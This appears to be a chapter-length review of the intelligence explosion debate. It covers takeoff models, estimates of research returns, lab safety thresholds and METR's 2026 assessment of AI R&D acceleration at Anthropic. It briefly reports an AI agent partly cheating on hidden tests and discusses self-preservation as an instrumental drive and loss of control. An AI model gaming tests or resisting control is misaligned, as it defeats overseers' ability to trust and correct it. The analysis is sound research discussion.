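### Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims

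The chapter changed hands before publication. In an abstract on the book's blog, Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, planned to set out the assumptions behind the idea, the evidence for them and why it mattered. In the published chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
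3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Muehlhauser and Salamon are cautious about the first claim. They review several ways of forecasting AI and find none reliable. One treats each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference as the toss of a weighted coin. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the chance of waiting 56 years without it would be only 0.3 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per year, it would be 57 per cent. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against AI arriving next year, but weak evidence about the next century. They conclude that AI this century is significantly probable, and admit that this claim "is not scientific".

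For the second claim, they list advantages a machine would have over a brain. It could use a warehouse full of hardware, send signals much faster than the 75 metres per second of a nerve fibre, and copy itself. If one AI became 10 per cent better at earning money, its owners could replace every other copy with it. These advantages are good reasons to expect machines to overtake people once they reach human level, but they bear less directly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires.

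Some of Muehlhauser and Salamon's evidence is thin. To suggest what extra hardware might do, they cite a correlation of about 0.35 between brain size and IQ in humans, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. They also count the Gödel machine and Hutter's AIXI among the difficult breakthroughs that AI researchers have already made. Both are important as theory, but neither is usable as it stands. A practical approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man.

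Karnofsky was one of the chapter's first outside critics. Supporters had recommended it to him as the clearest and most current statement of the institute's position, and he objected that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

### Two explanations of the gap

Little of this work went through refereed journals, possibly because academics penalised questions that were speculative and belonged to no single discipline. The journals that did publish the argument fit this explanation, since none was an obvious place for a claim about computer science and economic growth. Before 2010 they were journals of environmental studies, management and futures research, and Chalmers then published in a journal about consciousness. Karnofsky's remark about people laughing off the subject and Nordhaus's warning to fellow economists that it would read like science fiction also fit.

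The other explanation is that the writers were at fault because they invented their own vocabulary, ignored what others had written and avoided review. A newcomer to LessWrong had to learn "Friendliness", "foom" (a very fast takeoff) and "seed AI" before following an argument that Good had made in plain English. Karnofsky's complaints about low output and missing answers support this explanation, and Muehlhauser accepted much of his criticism.

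The evidence that a familiar form drew academic attention is mixed. Solomonoff used ordinary mathematics and published in a journal, but few people responded. Hanson built a standard growth model that any economist could have followed, yet other economists wrote little in reply. Private vocabulary cannot explain either case. On the other hand, physics journals published the mathematical universe hypothesis, which was at least as speculative as Good's argument. Chalmers put Good's argument into a form familiar to philosophers and drew a symposium of replies, but his reputation must have helped, so the case does not isolate the effect of form.

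Frank Tipler's article in that symposium is the clearest example of a journal publishing speculation. Tipler had done respected work on general relativity before he turned to a theory in which life eventually takes control of all the matter in the universe. The theory requires the universe to end by collapsing, whereas most cosmologists expect it to keep expanding. In the article, Tipler insisted on the collapse and treated general relativity as already contained in nineteenth-century mechanics. He also derived a system of ethics from a passage by the physicist Richard Feynman on scientific honesty, and claimed that any true AI would have to follow that system.

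The journal still published the article, although his claims were stranger than anything in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter and his vocabulary was just as idiosyncratic. But editors of special issues often invite commentaries and review them lightly, so his case is weak evidence about how referees would have treated an ordinary submission.

Manuscripts that leading journals rejected as too speculative would be better evidence of why so much of this work stayed informal. The published record would look the same whether writers expected rejection and never submitted anything or preferred to write for a blog. For MIRI, preference seems the better explanation, because its staff got chapters through review once they wrote in the usual form, although a book about the singularity was a sympathetic venue. Neither explanation fits the decades before MIRI well, because Good and Solomonoff did publish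 and were mostly ignored.

### What review added and what it missed

Muehlhauser and Salamon posted a version of their chapter online while it was still "under peer review" for the book, which left a rare record of informal review. One reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* suggested a clearer wording for a passage on why people cannot avoid making predictions about AI, and the published chapter uses it almost word for word.

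Other readers questioned Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. Under this definition, a machine could not become more intelligent just by adding hardware, although the draft listed hardware as an advantage. One reader pointed out that bacteria might count as smarter than people, since they achieve far less but use far fewer resources. Muehlhauser and Salamon kept the definition in the published chapter and conceded in a footnote that more hardware would bring more "optimization power" but not more intelligence.

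Another objection was that there may be no single score for intelligence. If A defeats B, B defeats C, and C defeats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, the three cannot be ranked by their power to achieve their goals. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on intelligence rising by a certain percentage each generation.

Readers also objected that copies of one person would share that person's opinions. A billion Einsteins, for example, might all neglect quantum physics because each would think little of it. The published passages on copying contain no answer to this objection, which came up again years later in the dispute over a company staffed by copies of one researcher. Another reader thought the section on AI drives and recursive self-improvement built "a lot of speculation on little evidence".

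The book's referees did not publish their reports, so outsiders cannot tell which other changes they asked for. The prospect of formal review probably helped in itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined their terms, said what they were not claiming and cited work on forecasting, psychology and neuroscience that earlier posts had often left out. But the referees accepted the generous account of AIXI and the Gödel machine, and they did not make the authors show that self-improvement would keep producing gains.

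The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* made a more basic mistake with Drew McDermott's commentary on Chalmers. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon, the journal printed a faulty draft after a misunderstanding with the editors, and they advised readers to use the corrected version on McDermott's website. McDermott had tried to show that no method of improving AI can be extended indefinitely, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that his standard was too strict because he required each improved program to solve every problem of a given size in a very hard class efficiently, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only programs that greatly outperform people.

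## Takeoff and AI safety research after 2014

Good's 1965 argument leaves open how quickly an intelligence explosion would unfold. Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to that question, using "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less. A slow takeoff would leave time for governments to pass laws and rival projects to catch up, but in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

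### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The formula that Thorstad later criticised defines the speed of a takeoff as optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence). People supply the design effort at first, but Bostrom expected the system itself to supply most of it eventually. He called the point where this begins the crossover.

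Suppose a laboratory's staff supply 100 units of effort a year, and the system supplies as many units as its intelligence score. The crossover, where the system's effort matches the staff's, comes at a score of 100. If each extra point then takes 10 units of effort, the system improves by (100 + 100)/10 = 20 points a year. How long it takes to reach 1,000 depends on how recalcitrance, the effort needed per point, changes from there.

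| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Years from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 6 |
| Stays at 10 | 17 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 73 |

The staff, the system and the initial speed are the same in all three cases, so the disagreement is entirely about recalcitrance, which the formula gives no way to measure. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so recalcitrance has none either. The formula predicts something only if someone estimates recalcitrance separately, because otherwise one could explain any takeoff afterwards, fast or slow, by saying that recalcitrance must have been low or high.

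### The book's reviewers

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, was more convinced by Bostrom's case for preparing than by his case for speed. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and that Bostrom's was clearer and more rigorous. He thought the book refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risks. But he also thought it "hardly settles" whether a rapid explosion was likely, and he collected three doubts:

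- Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. There is no single place to improve it, so no project could improve much faster than the rest of the world.
- The researcher Katja Grace questioned the crossover. She found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding for a technology and how fast it then improves.
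- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The same wall might explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

Grace's doubt is the hardest to reconcile with the formula. If a large increase in effort barely changes the rate of progress, a system that takes over its own design may not speed up progress much either. But funding is a crude measure of effort, since some of the money goes to higher pay for the same people. Bengio's wall is a case of rising recalcitrance, as in the last row of the table. His whale example is weaker evidence, because whales may need large brains to run their large bodies.

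Brundage concluded that settling these disputes would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, and that AI researchers had no consensus on either. In a 2015 review for *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow without limit, and that the case for AI quickly surpassing human intelligence was much weaker without this idealisation. Davis also thought that giving a superintelligence acceptable ethical guidelines would be easier than Bostrom supposed.

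Two of Bostrom's other theses do not depend on the speed of takeoff. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine as intelligent as Einstein might want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis, which develops Omohundro's argument about drives, is that agents with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Someone who accepts both theses has a reason to work on AI safety even if they expect a slow takeoff, which helps explain how the field could grow before the argument about speed was settled. Brundage reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research, $1.5 million of it towards a centre led by Bostrom.

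### Measuring takeoff by output and by computing power

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that does not require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows at about 3 per cent a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. If growth jumped from 3 per cent to 100 per cent without such a four-year period in between, takeoff would be fast.

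Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone built an extremely capable AI, someone would build a slightly worse one that would already be transforming the economy. People who expected a fast takeoff cited the jump from chimpanzees to humans, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that later made humans dominant, whereas AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can.

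His definition uses statistics that governments already collect, but they may lag behind AI progress. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, world output would hardly change until other firms adopted the results. A slow takeoff is also not necessarily safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and says he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

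Tom Davidson built a model of the transition itself in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His model works as follows:

1. Each level of automation requires a certain amount of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Twice as many chips running algorithms that are twice as efficient give four times as much.
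2. Companies invest in chips and research, so effective compute grows and AI can do more tasks.
3. Some of those tasks are in chip design and AI research, so effective compute grows faster.

Suppose that automating everything takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year halfway through, takeoff lasts three. Davidson's middle estimate was also about three years, with a wide range on either side. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two levels, which nobody has observed.

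### A software-only explosion

Davidson's model includes both software and chips, which take factories and years to make. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could cause runaway AI progress on existing chips. They assumed that AI systems could do all the research that improves AI, and examined the returns on that research. They defined their threshold in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

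If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r = 1, the extra difficulty and the extra researchers cancel out. The number r then plays the same role as the exponent a in the growth equation that separates exponential from explosive growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

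| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast an algorithm improved in the past with how fast the research on it grew. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI include about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a follow-up later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The low end of their range is well below the threshold, so the past data do not establish that an explosion would happen.

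With r, researchers could estimate Chalmers's proportionality thesis from records, although r measures how long improvements take and his thesis is about their size. In the model, software keeps improving for any r above zero, and r below 1 means only that each doubling takes longer than the last. Even with r = 0.7, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in 27 years. That would fit Chalmers's "within decades" if efficiency could stand in for intelligence, but nobody has shown that it can.

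### Experiments as a bottleneck

Historical estimates of r come from periods when both computing power and the number of researchers grew every year. In a software-only explosion, the chips stay the same, and a million AI researchers would have to share them for their experiments. Eth and Davidson treated this as one of the most important objections.

If people and computing power contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles the research done, then doubling the researchers alone multiplies the research done by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. This halves the effective value of r, so a value of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and progress slows down. If researchers accounted for 90 per cent of the contribution, the value would be 1.08, just over the threshold of 1.

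Eth and Davidson could reply that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given system, they can train twice as many. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. This works only if small experiments are a good guide to large systems, and R. A. Fairthorne had warned Good in 1962 that they might not be.

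Time is a separate constraint. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. This generalises the effect of a fixed research delay in Solomonoff's equations. Ord also thought recent models neglected growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if training a new system always takes at least a month, growth cannot become infinite, but each month's gain could still be larger than the last.

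Some researchers have shifted attention from superintelligence to technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. That would put great pressure on institutions even if no machine became vastly more intelligent than people.

### What the laboratories treat as a threshold

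AI companies have written versions of these questions into their safety policies. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a single threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise have made in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, since some of the extra work may not lead to better models.

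OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A system reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the research of a superhuman scientist, or if the company can, for several months, keep making major model improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework likewise has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and another for AI that could fully automate it.

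The factors of two and five do not come from the theory of an intelligence explosion. A company could double its pace once by giving every researcher a good assistant, then continue at that pace with r below 1. This is why Anthropic's condition about further acceleration matters, though it is also the hardest part to check in advance.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

The measurements began with companies assessing themselves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

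In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These results are compatible because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

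METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to data on training, computing power, staffing and the results of unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times.

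Other estimates had also come close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also gave estimates in the technical reports for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

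| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Under 2 |
| METR, from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 report | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 report | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models since October 2025, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, using different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
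| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats the last two rows as important limitations but still considers the central finding significant. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. The finding is therefore better evidence on Good's mechanism than a rising benchmark score alone, which could also result from more money for chips.

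The estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But according to Infobae, METR thinks the figure could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

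Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR has described one reason large gains for individuals can produce small gains overall, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his model. If half the work is something other than coding, and the coding cannot proceed without it, even instant coding can at most double the output. By the same reasoning, a twelvefold gain on only half the work would make the whole about 1.85 times as fast. This figure is close to METR's estimate only by coincidence, because nobody has measured those shares.

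On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, which superseded its September finding. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. He also notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

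A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark results reflect research that has already happened. If it waits for them, it may not recognise an acceleration until after it has begun. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that this had happened to it before. But outsiders can examine past scores more easily than forecasts, and Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from what METR could publish.

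Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If so, companies may be least willing to publish the best evidence about an intelligence explosion. METR's assessment is more independent than Anthropic's own figures, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

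### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI's measures are harder to interpret. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on its internal "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement, against 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The tests include debugging research systems, speeding up the programs that run on AI chips, and improving another model. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score therefore cannot mean that AI is 57.9 per cent of the way to recursive self-improvement.

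In September OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", and that its next goal was a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026, *AI是怎么"自己教自己"的*). This result is also self-reported. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. By that definition, people still choose what to research, so the intern could speed up a laboratory's work but could not run the laboratory itself.

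OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" level for self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company to do so. The smaller claim that Astra is useful as an assistant does not establish whether OpenAI's pace of progress has doubled.

### Experiments on recursion itself

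A laboratory can speed up without any system becoming better at improving its successors. A few experiments look more directly at whether AI systems can improve other AI systems. In July 2026 the start-up Weco reported that an agent called AIDE² had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result outperformed a version engineers had refined for two years. The run produced seven successive improvements, with gains on tasks the agent had not seen. 虎嗅网 notes that hidden tests reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and that nobody had shown that the improved agent was better at improving another one.

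That missing comparison matters most for Good's argument, and the Darwin Gödel Machine left it open too. Wen's September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. But it concludes that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Another experiment, A-Evolve-Training, tried different training methods on a language model and slightly raised its test results over four cycles. Peter Bentley of University College London told Live Science that systems have improved through feedback for decades, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. He thought it far harder to build AI that could do research on its own, develop its own hardware and test the results in the real world. His point about feedback is fair, and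 four small gains cannot show whether returns are rising or falling. Developing hardware is less essential, since in the software-only argument the chips stay the same.

### Forecasts and sceptics

On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known figures in machine learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on how fast AI might improve. They reported that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Bengio's participation is notable because he had suggested in 2015 that there might be a wall of complexity, although a forecast for the next two years does not rule out a wall later. Pachocki and Clark know the laboratories' unpublished work, but their employers have an interest in the answer.

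The technology writer Ramez Naam took the opposite view the same month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He saw no sign that an explosion had started, because he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His argument was reasonable on the public evidence. As thezvi acknowledges, someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once but otherwise continued at its earlier rate. METR's higher estimate relies on unreleased models and came out after Naam wrote. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took the possibility of an explosion seriously, had also forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

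METR's finding still does not refute Naam's view of the intelligence explosion itself. Cunningham and colleagues had concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, and a doubled pace is consistent with that. Showing that the feedback had become self-sustaining would require a series of such measurements in which the pace rose each time and AI accounted for the rise.

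### Which of the older premises this work tests

The recent work mainly tests whether returns diminish, one of the premises people debated before 2015. Estimates of r and of Anthropic's pace bear directly on McDermott's objection that the gains might shrink, but only over the range from present systems to slightly better ones. Chalmers's argument requires the gains to continue far beyond the human level, where nobody has data.

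The measurements are less informative about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind, the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, but this may not mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, because METR had Anthropic's unreleased models and not those of its rivals.

Researchers have replaced some premises instead of testing them. Good began with a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. In newer models, feedback begins when AI does part of the research, long before such a machine exists. Researchers now use software efficiency, economic output and benchmark scores in place of general intelligence. This avoids the need for a single scale of intelligence but leaves the link to superintelligence unproven. Developers have also replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with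 tests.

The new measurements don't address Good's last condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. A company can measure how much faster its research is going without learning what its systems would do if nobody supervised them. Omohundro's drives and the obstacle from Löb's theorem are about what such systems would do. According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki has said publicly that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed over the long term.
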